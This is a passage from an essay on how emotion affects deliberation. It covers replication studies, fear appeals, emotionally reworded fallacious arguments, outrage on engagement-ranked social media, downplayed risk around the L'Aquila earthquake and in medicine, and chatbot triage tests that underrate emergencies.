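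A similar finding did not replicate. In 2004 David DeSteno and colleagues reported that anger created an automatic bias against people arbitrarily assigned to another group. Dang, Ekim and colleagues (2020), in *Is there prejudice from thin air?*, repeated the experiment with 99 students in Sweden. They told all the students that they were "figure-oriented" and measured how quickly they could pair their own group, or the other one, with positive words. Angry students showed no bias, and the data were nearly four times as likely if anger had no such effect as if it did. The students may not have been angry enough, since those in the anger condition rated their anger at only 3.58 out of 9 when the experiment ended. Anger may also have had no effect because people had no existing stereotypes of these groups for it to activate.

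Other research on emotion and judgment has had similar problems. One theory held that strong feelings about an outcome make people less sensitive to its likelihood, which would be a clear example of emotion weakening a reason's influence. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a large international project found a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, researchers made people feel awe in five of six experiments but never reproduced the changes in judgment or behaviour that earlier studies had reported.

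Two emotions can also involve similar arousal yet affect judgment differently. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fearful people are pessimistic about risks while angry people are optimistic about them. A 2025 replication, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, supported their theory only in part, and not for willingness to take risks. It also concerned how fearful or angry people generally are, rather than how they feel at a given moment. But if fear and anger do have opposite effects, knowing how aroused people are is not enough to predict how they will judge a risk.

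Laboratories seldom produce very strong arousal, because ethics committees will not let researchers terrify people and video clips enrage few students. Failed replications therefore do not refute a hypothesis about such arousal, but there is also little direct evidence that it gets around deliberation above some threshold, or where that threshold would be.

### When anxiety makes people look things up

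The political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen argue that emotion can make people deliberate more. According to their affective intelligence theory, people usually rely on habits, such as voting for their usual party. When something unfamiliar or threatening makes them anxious, they stop relying on habit, pay attention and look for information. Worry about the emergency department might lead a resident to read a health authority's plan for the first time.

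Research on vaccination offers some evidence that fear can aid deliberation. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and concluded that frightening messages generally improved how people searched for and processed information. But people who search more do not necessarily deliberate well, since a frightened person may look mainly for reports that confirm her fear. The only study in the review that measured behaviour found that a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

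Affective intelligence theory conflicts with the view that emotion always crowds out reasons, but it is compatible with emotion doing so above some level of intensity. Moderate anxiety could lead the resident to check the health authority's website, while terror could prevent her from reading it. A study that compared only calm people with slightly anxious ones would detect the benefit of mild anxiety but not any harm caused by stronger fear.

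### Whether very strong fear backfires

Researchers on fear appeals have looked for a different upper limit, the point beyond which more fear makes a message less persuasive. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces the idea to a 1953 study by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who described defensive responses to alarming messages. People may stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget or play down the threat. If very frightening messages provoke these defences, moderately frightening ones should persuade better.

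Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, messages that depicted more fear moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations further toward the recommendation than messages that depicted less fear or none. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could carry out the recommendation or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did not. The studies with and without this assurance may have differed in other ways.

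To test whether very strong fear backfires, Tannenbaum and colleagues used only experiments with at least three levels of depicted fear, because one researcher's "moderate" message may be another's "low" one. In these 21 samples, high fear was no more or less persuasive than moderate fear (average difference −0.05, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). They suggest that fear appeals reach a maximum effect, beyond which more fear neither helps nor hurts.

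The interval includes both a moderate backfire and a modest benefit, and individual results ranged from a gain of 1.06 standard deviations to a loss of 2.58. The analysis compared messages by how much fear they depicted, not people by how frightened they were, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of the fear people felt. The dispute continues. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who think such appeals work only in rare cases, and supporters who think they work widely.

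Even a precise result would be weak evidence about deliberation, because a frightening message about tetanus could persuade people to get vaccinated by showing them a good reason or by panicking them, and both would count as success. The result is more useful for judging whether persuaders have an incentive to exaggerate. If the effect of fear appeals does level off, a campaigner or language model trying to persuade people has little to gain on average by making a moderately frightening message extremely frightening, though the moderate message may already exaggerate the danger.

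### Emotional wording and bad arguments

The experiment closest to an AI system's use of emotion tested whether emotional wording hides bad reasoning. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) started with 200 short arguments from educational websites, each containing one of five fallacies: generalizing from too few cases, attacking the person, appealing to popularity, mistaking a sequence of events for a cause, or arguing in a circle.

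Four language models then made the arguments more emotional by either adding a short personal story, adding a sentence that conjures up a scene, or inserting and substituting emotionally loaded words. For example, a model added a sentence about the joy of watching ferrets dart around the room to an argument that they must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. In another argument, that people who don't like K-pop are racist, "don't like" became "hate". The four new versions of each argument brought the total to 1,000.

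Three people with higher education in the US or UK judged each argument. They chose the fallacy it contained, if any, and the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing the argument was. They reported a fallacy in about 91 per cent of the original arguments and 86 per cent of the emotional ones, a relative drop of 5.5 per cent.

People were worse at naming the right fallacy when the argument was emotional. The researchers measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when people catch a type of fallacy and falls when they see it where it isn't. The score was .563 for the original arguments and averaged about .48 for the emotional ones, a relative drop of 14.5 per cent. The lowest score for any combination of model and technique was .380, when a model called Qwen3-32B used loaded words. Length does not seem to explain the drop, because people did better when the models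 added more words. Chen and colleagues suggest that loaded words obscure the flaw because they are spread through the argument, whereas a story is added beside the original argument and leaves it intact.

However, people rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, and 59 per cent of all ratings were the lowest possible. Many people apparently failed to identify the flaw but still thought the argument was bad.

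The size of the drop is uncertain for other reasons. The models sometimes changed an argument's reasoning when they rewrote it, so a reader who disagreed with the original label was not necessarily wrong. All the arguments were fallacious, so the emotional wording may have made readers less inclined to call anything a fallacy rather than worse at telling good arguments from bad. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and rewrites by newer ones might hide flaws better.

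Detection also varied with the emotion people said they felt:

| Strongest emotion felt | Fallacy detection (F1) |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment | .528 |
| Anger | .501 |
| Surprise | .464 |
| Disgust | .461 |
| None | .437 |
| Sadness | .337 |
| Fear | .283 |

Only fear differed significantly from no emotion (p = .023), though sadness came close (p = .054). Eight of the 21 pairwise comparisons between categories were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so the low scores for fear and sadness are probably not just noise. Angry readers did at least as well as those who felt nothing, which does not fit well with the idea that high arousal in general impairs reasoning.

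But the researchers did not assign these emotions at random. They asked the models to arouse particular emotions, and readers often felt a different one or none. Some readers may have felt fear because they missed the fallacy, since someone who takes an alarming argument seriously has more reason to be afraid. Likewise, some may have enjoyed an argument because they saw how silly it was. Chen and colleagues found that readers who felt fear, sadness or enjoyment rated arguments as more convincing, but this could have similar explanations.

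The comparison between original and emotional wording is better evidence, since the researchers controlled the wording. It suggests that emotional wording can make a flaw somewhat harder to identify, but it is not evidence that this effect begins at a threshold of arousal. The researchers did not measure how strongly readers felt, and about half the time readers reported no emotion. Some of the material, such as a sentence about playful ferrets, is unlikely to have stirred strong feeling. If such mild material makes fallacies harder to spot, a message can interfere with deliberation without arousing people very much.

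### Clear thinking and fitting emotion

Strong arousal probably impairs some kinds of deliberation, although the evidence that it narrows attention is better than the evidence for a general threshold beyond which deliberation suffers. But an emotion can impair deliberation without being too strong for the situation. Someone trapped in a burning building may be so terrified that she keeps pulling at a locked door and never notices the open window. Her terror makes her think badly, but it is no greater than the danger merits. If there were no window and the door were only stiff, the same narrow focus might save her.

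A person can also feel a disproportionate emotion and still deliberate well. The burglar-alarm company's alerts might make a resident far too afraid, but she might still compare prices carefully and notice a false claim in the company's brochure.

A twinge of fear is too weak a response to the approaching hurricane, so it is also out of proportion, even though it involves hardly any arousal. High arousal is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an emotion to be out of proportion.

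## Moral outrage on platforms that rank by engagement

Laboratory experiments rarely make people very angry. To study emotion on a larger scale, researchers have used social media records of millions of people reacting to real events, some of them furiously. Many have focused on moral outrage, which is anger at a perceived moral violation, usually with a wish to see someone blamed or punished. Much of this work concerns Twitter, now called X. Like other large platforms, it uses engagement ranking, which gives priority to the posts it predicts will get the most clicks, replies and shares.

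People who say that engagement-ranked platforms amplify outrage can mean four different things, any of which could happen without the others. Suppose a bus driver pulls away from an elderly man in the rain, and a passenger called Priya posts about it. She may write more furiously than she feels. If the post gets many likes, she may write the next one even more furiously. The platform may show her post to more people than it shows a calm post about the same incident. And readers may think she is angrier than she is.

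### Rewards for outrage

People can learn from likes and shares to post outrage only if outraged posts get more of them. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) looked for such a difference in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, using 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word with both a moral and an emotional meaning was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. These words included "kill", "protest" and "compassion", so the result concerns moral emotion in general rather than just outrage.

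Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the result with the original data but doubted what it meant. They applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as Covid-19 and the #MeToo movement. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six, and one of those results disappeared when the researchers controlled for factors such as the writer's follower count. In the other four, the words had no clear relationship with sharing or were associated with less of it.

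Burton and colleagues then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. The letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five they were a better predictor than moral-emotional words alone. People presumably don't share tweets because they contain these letters. Tweets differ in length, topic, author and much else, so a large collection will contain correlations that don't explain why people share.

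Brady and colleagues replied in 2025 with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, which included a replication with a preregistered analysis. In a sample of 849,266, each moral-emotional word was associated with about 15 per cent more sharing. FORRT records a pooled estimate of 13 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 20. The correlation is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the first data set, but more data of the same type cannot show whether the words cause the sharing. The correlation also seems to depend on the subject. In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 study of Chinese social media, moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals for a problem, but the effect weakened or reversed when the topic was how institutions govern.

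*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, tested whether people learn to express more outrage when it earns approval. The study used 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers used software trained to recognise outrage to check whether people posted more of it the day after their outraged tweets had received more approval. They allowed for how much each person usually tweeted, how much outrage they had posted that week and how much approval their other tweets had received.

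When the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, that person posted 2 to 3 per cent more outraged tweets the next day. Brady and colleagues point out that small changes can add up across a platform and over time. But the effect was smaller for people with a longer history of tweeting, so it may not keep growing. Other explanations are also possible, such as a scandal that gets worse overnight and makes people angrier, although the result held up when the researchers allowed for events on particular days.

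They therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants chose 30 times between two real political tweets to repost, one outraged and one neutral, and could earn a bonus by collecting likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and people chose them more and more often. In the second, outraged tweets earned more likes for one group and neutral tweets did for the other, and each group shifted toward the kind that earned more. People can therefore learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, depending on what the audience approves of. The same is presumably true of a language model trained on audience approval.

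What other people post also affects how much outrage people express. Some participants first scrolled through a feed in which three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage. When they then chose a tweet to post, they usually picked one that did too, even on their first turn, before they had received any likes. On Twitter itself, people with more ideologically extreme contacts expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict. They also responded less to likes, perhaps because they already knew what their contacts approved of. However, people may also choose extreme contacts because they are already outraged.

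These experiments are good evidence that rewards can change which posts people choose, but not that rewards make anyone angrier, since a participant could pick the outraged tweet purely for the bonus. Brady and colleagues say their conclusions concern the expression of outrage and not the emotion itself, which they could not measure.

### What ranking adds

A person's feed may be angry because of the accounts they follow, however the platform orders the posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, largely separated the effect of ranking from that of users' choices by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person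 followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author seemed, and how each tweet made them feel.

Tweets chosen by engagement ranking seemed to express more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. Readers felt angrier too, by 0.27 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.37 for political ones.

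The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking introduced them to, and writers may have learned to produce what the ranking favours. Both would make the chronological feed angrier than it would be without ranking, so the comparison could understate the total effect. It could also overstate the effect, because people who answer questions about every tweet may react more strongly than people who scroll past most of them.

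For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking doesn't serve people's stated preferences about politics. Stated preferences are not a good guide to how much anger is fitting, though, since people may prefer not to read about real atrocities. The researchers' simulated feed of tweets people said they wanted was less angry, but it also contained fewer tweets from political opponents and about as much hostility toward them.

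In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 people install a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds as they used the platform during the 2024 US election season. A language model identified posts that combined several forms of partisan hostility or antidemocratic feeling, such as support for undemocratic practices. The extension made no changes for three days, then for a week it moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

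People rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys in the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Sadness changed by about 4 points in the same directions. Calm and excitement didn't change detectably.

Because Piccardi and colleagues assigned the feeds at random, this is strong evidence that the content of a feed affects how angry people are while they read it. But the surveys often appeared just after a hostile post, or just after the spot where the extension had removed one, so they mainly measured immediate reactions. In a survey after the experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how often people remembered feeling these emotions on social media that week. The researchers take this to mean that the effects were short-lived. It may also mean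 that a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time" is too crude to detect them.

The researchers chose posts for their hostility, so the experiment did not test engagement ranking itself. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts did not get more than other political posts. Ranking may therefore spread hostility partly by favouring political posts in general.

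There is less evidence about lasting effects. Milli and colleagues note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political parties over periods of up to three months, but those experiments measured attitudes toward opponents rather than outrage. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* did measure felt outrage, and found that people reported 0.19 standard deviations more of it when they had used Twitter than when they had not. However, people may also open Twitter because something has already outraged them.

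### What readers think others feel

In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), William Brady and colleagues tested whether people misjudge each other's outrage. They contacted Twitter users in real time, asked how outraged they were, and compared their answers with what observers inferred from the tweets. The research involved 333 users and 650 observers, according to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*. Observers thought the users were more outraged than the users said they were. They did not overestimate happiness in the same way, so they were not simply rating every emotion too high.

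Writers could be responsible for this result, though it is usually described as readers' mistake. Suppose Priya's outrage is at 30 out of 100, her post expresses outrage at 50, and readers conclude that she feels 50. They have read the post correctly but overestimate her outrage because she exaggerated it. Now suppose her post expresses exactly the 30 she feels, but readers take it for 50. In both cases, readers' estimate is 20 points above what Priya would report feeling. Comparing authors' reported feelings with readers' estimates therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from exaggerated writing and how much from misreading. Researchers would also need to measure how much outrage the posts express.

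The paper is nonetheless some of the best evidence that people may express more outrage online than they feel, which is otherwise mostly conjecture. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated observations in three of the paper's five studies, corrected it and got the same results. One of these results was that people judged the whole network to be much more outraged when their feed showed tweets whose authors tend to seem more outraged than they are, rather than other tweets. Carriere reanalysed the original data, so the findings still need a replication with new participants.

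Readers can also overestimate a group's emotion after judging each member correctly. Schöne, Rocklage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overestimation in the Aggregation of Emotional Intensity of Social Media Content*, in experiments with 1,051 people. In the basic version, people read an invented news story and four to ten comments on it. They rated how emotional each comment was from 0 to 100 and then estimated the average of their ratings. Their estimates were about 2 points higher than the actual average, and the error grew by roughly half a point with each additional comment.

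An advantage of this design is that it compares each person's estimate with that person's own ratings, so it doesn't depend on what the writers felt. But an error of 2 points out of 100 is small. It was no larger for negative comments than for positive ones, except in an experiment that used single words, so it isn't specific to outrage. Schöne and colleagues expected people to overestimate because they remember intense comments better. People did remember intense comments better, but those who showed this tendency most strongly didn't overestimate the most.

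The error seemed larger when people judged a whole feed. After reading six stories with comments, they rated the feed about 4 points more emotional than the average of the ratings they had given its comment sections. But they were rating the feed's "total average emotionality", and some may have thought "total" meant that a longer feed should score higher. In another experiment, people tended to pick the more intense comments as the most representative of how others would react.

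These errors could increase the outrage people feel. In *Amplification of emotion on social media*, Goldenberg and Willer suggest that people tend to conform to the emotion they see in their feeds. If they overestimate that emotion, they will conform to stronger outrage than anyone feels, and others will then conform to theirs. Some computer models of groups behave this way, but nobody has yet shown how much of the outrage on a real platform arises this way.

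### Comparing outrage with the wrong

None of these studies compares outrage with the seriousness of what people are outraged about, so they don't show whether the outrage is proportionate. Milli and colleagues compare one feed with another, and the research on overperception compares readers' estimates with authors' reports. Both baselines are sensible for other purposes.

Suppose Priya feels outrage at 30 and expresses it at 45, and the average post in an engagement-ranked feed expresses it at 55. If the driver simply didn't see the old man, the incident might merit 10. Then even what Priya feels is too strong, but a researcher who used her feeling as the baseline would miss this. If the driver saw the man, laughed and shut the door on his arm, the incident might merit 70. Then the average post still expresses too little outrage, and both Priya's exaggeration and the ranking have moved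 the displayed outrage closer to what the incident merits.

The ranking studies are also hard to interpret because an engagement-ranked feed may contain angrier tweets partly because the events they discuss are worse. A chronological feed includes whatever people posted in the last few minutes, much of it trivial. To find out whether ranking exaggerates anger, researchers could audit the two feeds as with the two newspapers that covered the town's water, checking whether the ranked posts are angrier about both minor and serious events.

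The research on rewards gives a less direct reason for suspicion. In the simulated Twitter, people's choices changed with the likes they received, although the political issues stayed the same. Outrage that responds to likes will match the seriousness of a wrong only if the likes do. People who post for approval can therefore easily drift into expressing more or less outrage than the facts merit, though this doesn't show that any particular post was excessive.

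Overestimating other people's outrage is different, because it is a mistake no matter how serious the wrong was. If readers think Priya's outrage is at 50 when it is at 30, they are wrong about her, though they may be right about the bus driver.

### When thousands of people are right to be annoyed

Suppose someone films the meeting where Dana's colleague left her out of the thanks, and the clip spreads online. Twenty thousand strangers each feel mildly annoyed for a minute and write that he was rude. None of them has overreacted, but he has received 20,000 rebukes for a careless omission.

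In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), the psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin found that a comment condemning an offensive post could seem admirable on its own but look like bullying when many others had condemned the post too. People thought worse of the commenter in the second case, partly because the crowd made them sympathise with the offender.

The crowd's anger isn't disproportionate just because many people feel it, since the strangers' feelings don't add up to one enormous anger that somebody has. Their effects on the colleague do add up, and he may be humiliated or lose his job. If the total anger had to match the offence, each stranger would be entitled to only a tiny fraction of the mild annoyance that one person could fittingly feel, and the fraction would shrink whenever someone else saw the clip. That is hard to believe, because the omission was just as rude when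 the last viewer saw it as when the first did.

The last viewer has a good reason not to post, since one more rebuke will add to a punishment that is already excessive. But inferring that she should not be annoyed would be the moralistic fallacy again. The pile-on is mainly a problem with how people express and act on outrage, and they can cause it without feeling more outrage than the situation merits.

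But a crowd may also change what its members feel. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* reports that in two studies with hypothetical scenarios, people's moral emotions depended on whether they thought others condemned the act. The researchers then asked 687 people in Japan about real violations they had witnessed and how many others they thought would condemn those violations. Visible popularity may have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes eight studies, some of which varied a post's likes and retweets, and reports that posts that seemed to be going viral were more likely to provoke outrage.

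It can be reasonable to get angrier because others are angry. If 20,000 people condemn a man, their condemnation is some evidence that he did something serious, so stronger anger may fit the evidence even if it is out of proportion to what he did. But the evidence is weak if they all watched the same ten-second clip, and weaker still if the platform has shown mostly the angriest of them.

Repetition may also have the opposite effect. *Normalizing* (Lewis, 2025) quotes a paper in which Daniel Effron and William Brady argue that repeatedly hearing the same information about a transgression dampens people's emotional responses and can make them condemn it less. So people who have seen the clip ten times may be less annoyed than the omission merits, while new viewers keep sending the colleague more rebukes than he deserves.

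## Playing down emotion that is merited

People who see an offence too often may stop minding it as much as they should. A speaker can also leave an audience feeling too little with a single message. Too little fear can be more dangerous than too much, but playing down emotion gets less attention than exaggerating it, perhaps because a calm speaker seems responsible.

### Four ways to play something down

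Suppose contaminated water has killed three people in a town and the water company has to tell its customers. It could understate the facts by saying that one person died. That would be false, and customers who believed it might feel exactly as much fear as one death merits.

The company could instead report all three deaths accurately, but in the fourth paragraph of a notice headed "Service update". Nothing in the notice would be false, but its tone and emphasis would play down the deaths. A shopping assistant's descriptions have the same fault when they are warm about one product and flat about a rival. Flat wording does not always play down merited emotion, though, as the clinic's letter about the harmless spot showed.

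A third option is to announce that the water is safe again before the test results arrive. Even if the announcement turns out to be true, the company had no grounds for it and so misrepresented the strength of its evidence.

Finally, the company could tell a worried customer that she is overreacting, which is a claim about her fear rather than the water. If her fear fits the danger, the claim is false, even if the company has told her everything it knows about the deaths. She may still believe all the facts but feel embarrassed about being afraid. If she really is overreacting, the remark may be helpful, like the friend's remark to Sophie that her faux pas wasn't that embarrassing.

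### Before the L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, months of small tremors unnerved people in L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) describes how a local laboratory technician added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon gas, a method that scientists do not accept. On 30 March a stronger tremor shook the city. The next day, the national civil protection department brought six scientists there for a meeting of its Major Risks Commission.

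The scientists knew that such swarms of tremors seldom lead to a major earthquake, but also that they could not rule one out. A 1988 analysis of three other Italian areas had found that about 2 per cent of medium-sized shocks in swarms were followed by a major earthquake within days. According to the minutes, the geophysicist Enzo Boschi said that an earthquake like the one that destroyed L'Aquila in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, "but the possibility cannot be totally excluded". A 1999 survey had listed more than 550 masonry buildings in the city with a medium to high risk of collapsing in a major earthquake.

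Before the meeting, however, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had told television reporters that the situation was "certainly normal" and posed "no danger". He said scientists kept assuring him that it was favourable, because the tremors were discharging energy. When a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed. The claim about energy seems to be wrong, and two of the scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with it. At the press conference after the meeting, according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, he and the mayor urged people to stay calm and said the scientists thought that no major earthquake was on the way.

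Families in L'Aquila traditionally left their houses after a strong tremor and spent the night outside. After another tremor on the evening of 5 April, a surgeon called Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to go out. He remembered the official assurances, which he later called "anaesthetizing", and persuaded them to stay inside. At 3.32 the next morning an earthquake destroyed their building and killed his wife and daughter, who were among 309 people who died in the earthquake.

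The earthquake does not show that the residents should have been terrified beforehand, because a major earthquake was unlikely on the evidence available then. Some people may have been more afraid than the radon predictions justified. But a small chance of being crushed in an old building merits some fear, surely enough to keep up a habit that involves one uncomfortable night. De Bernardinis could have calmed people by explaining that nobody can predict earthquakes, that a large one was unlikely, and that they should still go outside after a strong shock. By saying there was no danger, he understated the risk and claimed scientific support he did not have.

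### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and the six scientists with manslaughter. More than 5,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that the seven were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake. The prosecutor replied that he knew nobody could have predicted it, and that the seven were charged over how they had assessed and communicated the risk.

In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had requested. Physics World reports that the judge accused them of taking part uncritically in a "media operation". In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The court acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Eos reports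 that the appeal judges blamed him partly because of the interview he gave before the meeting. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes in November 2015.

The higher courts therefore distinguished between what the scientists had concluded and what the official had told the public. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), a discussion of the final judgment, the jurist Domenico Notaro notes that both courts considered the commission's work substantially correct. He criticises the remaining conviction because he thinks the courts stretched the idea of negligence to cover a failure of organisation.

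Civil courts have disagreed about whether the reassurance changed what people did. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families* describes a case in which a judge ordered the government to pay. But in July 2024, ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* reported that a court had upheld a ruling against the relatives of seven young victims. According to the L'Unione Sarda article, the judges found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced those seven. Such evidence is often hard to find in cases of deflation, because people who panic usually do something that others can see, whereas someone who has lost a fitting fear may just go to bed as usual.

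### False reassurance in medicine

Doctors constantly have to reassure people, and they are usually right to do so. According to a figure cited in *Unintended consequences of an 'all-clear' diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, nine in ten patients urgently investigated for cancer turn out not to have it. The worry is that these patients may be slow to report a different symptom later. Someone who hears that a lump is harmless may conclude that she is healthy in general and wait months before mentioning a cough.

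Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle (2015), in *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, reviewed research on this problem published from 1990 to early 2014. Their title refers to two possible causes of delay, too much reassurance and too little support. A patient who felt the doctor considered her a nuisance may hesitate to come back, even if she is still worried.

There is some evidence that an all-clear can delay a later cancer diagnosis, but much of it comes from small studies that looked back at patients who already had cancer. Such studies leave out everyone who had an all-clear and never became ill, and patients may remember their earlier appointments differently once they know the diagnosis. It is therefore hard to say how often the delay happens, but because nine in ten patients get an all-clear, even an uncommon delay could harm many people.

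This type of deflation can happen even when the doctor said nothing wrong. The all-clear may have been true, well supported and kindly put, but the patient may have applied it to a symptom it didn't cover. A doctor can reduce the risk by telling the patient which new symptoms she should come back for.

### Telling people not to be angry

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) that playing down someone's anger can be wrong even if it does no further damage. She starts with a 1965 debate in which the writer James Baldwin described what white Americans had done to black Americans. His opponent, the conservative editor William F. Buckley Jr., agreed that the situation was "dastardly" but argued that dwelling on it angrily would only make things worse for black people.

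Srinivasan compares this to a man who cheats on his partner and then tells her not to be angry, because her anger will make him cheat more. Even if he is right about the effect, he has told her how to manage him when she asked him to answer for the betrayal. Srinivasan thinks the partner now has two complaints, one about the affair and one about his refusal to consider whether her anger is justified. People who call an angry woman "shrill" similarly treat her anger as a symptom of her character, even though she has given reasons for it.

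For Srinivasan, anger is apt only if there has been a real moral violation, the angry person knows about it and is angry because of it, and the anger is proportional to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about enjoying your cooking would not be apt. She adds in a footnote that anger can be apt without being perfectly proportioned, much as people can know things without being perfect reasoners. This matters because people can nearly always find something slightly excessive in a furious person's reaction and use it as an excuse to ignore what she is furious about.

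Anger often does make things worse. It can alienate allies and provoke retaliation, as Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument. She mentions a victim of racism whose blood pressure would rise dangerously if he got angry. A doctor would have a good reason to want him calm, and it would be cruel to insist that he get angry because the situation merits it.

These claims are compatible, because one is about what happened to the man and the other is about what he should do now. The doctor can tell him that he has every right to be furious and needs to calm down for the sake of his heart. But the doctor shouldn't suggest that the racism was minor because the anger is dangerous, which would be the moralistic fallacy with a medical reason in place of a moral one.

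Srinivasan would add that the man still loses something if he takes the advice. She thinks being angry at an injustice is a way of appreciating how bad it is, and that this has value in itself, as appreciating a beautiful painting does. Victims of injustice often have to choose between feeling what their situation merits and improving it. She calls having to make this choice "affective injustice", a wrong on top of the original one. She accepts that giving up the anger may sometimes be worth it, but thinks people who say it always is need to argue for that claim.

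Her view is persuasive about Buckley, who could have done something about how white Americans responded to black anger but treated that response as unchangeable. It applies less clearly to a nurse or a friend who did nothing to create the choice. They can avoid the second wrong fairly easily by acknowledging the first before suggesting that the person calm down.

### Chatbots that underrate emergencies

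Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they ask a doctor, and in January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for this purpose. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Doctors wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and the researchers made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had said it was nothing serious. For each of the 960 versions, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once.

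In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended waiting a day or two. For one asthma patient, it identified a blood test result as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by sending them to a routine appointment. Like the newspaper that covered cloudy water and three deaths with nearly the same intensity, it often responded too similarly to minor and serious cases.

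The figure for emergencies covers only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 further responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies.

The result also depends on how researchers ask the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergencies to six other models. The models underrated the emergencies 17 per cent of the time with the original multiple-choice prompt, 50 per cent when they answered a patient's message in their own words, and 21 per cent when they had to answer that same message with a single letter. The free-text answers that counted as errors typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared. Such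 advice hardly plays the problem down, and a doctor who checked a sample of the answers rated nearly all of them safe.

Other tests have found smaller shortfalls. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated high-risk cases in 4 of 50 responses, a second chatbot in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the rates of underrating across all cases ranged from 10 to 22 per cent. But in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one.

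These researchers tested only what the chatbots recommended and did not measure emotion. A patient who reads that she can wait two days will probably be less afraid than one who reads that she should leave now.

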